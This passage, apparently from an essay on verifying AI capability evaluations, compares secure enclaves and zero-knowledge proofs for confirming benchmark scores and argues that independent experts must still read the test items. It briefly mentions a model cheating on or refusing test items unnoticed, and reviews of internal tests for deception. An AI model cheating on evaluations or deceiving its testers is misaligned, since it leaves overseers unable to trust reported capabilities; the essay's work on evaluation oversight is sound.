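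Running the test in the enclave gives both sides good evidence that this model got this score on these items. It also keeps the questions hidden from the developer, whereas a test through the developer's API would reveal them. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and the result depends on nobody finding a way into the enclave.

In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 family of chips, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the secure mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, so speed isn't the main obstacle. But experience with real evaluations is limited. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used software from the non-profit OpenMined on H100 enclaves, but it involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

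Secrecy also creates a problem for the evaluator, because if only the score leaves the enclave, nobody can read the model's responses and notice that it refused, cheated or misunderstood the instructions. The parties could agree to release them to the evaluator, but the developer might worry about what the responses reveal.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than a trusted chip, to show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first commits to the model's weights and the test items. It then runs the test, and software translates the calculation into a huge set of equations that all hold only if every step is correct. A verifier uses random numbers to combine the equations into a few quick checks. A false step would almost certainly make a check fail. Additional random numbers hide the weights and the test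 items.

In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed using such proofs for benchmark scores. Anyone could then confirm that a model with a particular commitment scored 93 out of 150 without seeing the model or the test. They would still need evidence that the company's customers were using the same model.

The difficulty is the amount of computing these proofs require. Also in 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, which took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to model size, Llama 3.1 405B would need nearly eight hours per run. Assuming one run per answer, proving the answers to 33 questions would take about 11 days on similar equipment. With 32 attempts at each question, as in OpenAI's biorisk test, it would take almost a year. More machines would shorten the wait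 but not reduce the total work, and long tasks with tools would be even harder to prove.

### Why someone still has to read the items

Suppose the developer in the invented example says that 90 of its questions require diagnosis, but the answers to all 90 are in a well-known manual. The hashes would match, the enclave would report 93 correct answers, and the zero-knowledge proof would be valid. These checks would confirm the score without revealing that the claim about diagnosis was wrong. A faulty answer key would also pass them, because the software can confirm only that it compared the responses with the key.

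Only someone who reads the items and understands the subject can find such problems. METR had to see the question to notice that "<50%" was a poor lowest option. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of this kind, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. There seems to be no similar review yet of OpenAI's private biology tests.

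A developer could arrange such a check with existing technology. It could publish hashes of its items and thresholds before testing, then let two or three independent biologists read a random 30 items and mark the model's answers themselves. The biologists would need the right to publish their conclusions, except for hazardous details, without the developer's approval. For a test of 150 short answers, this review would probably take a few days.
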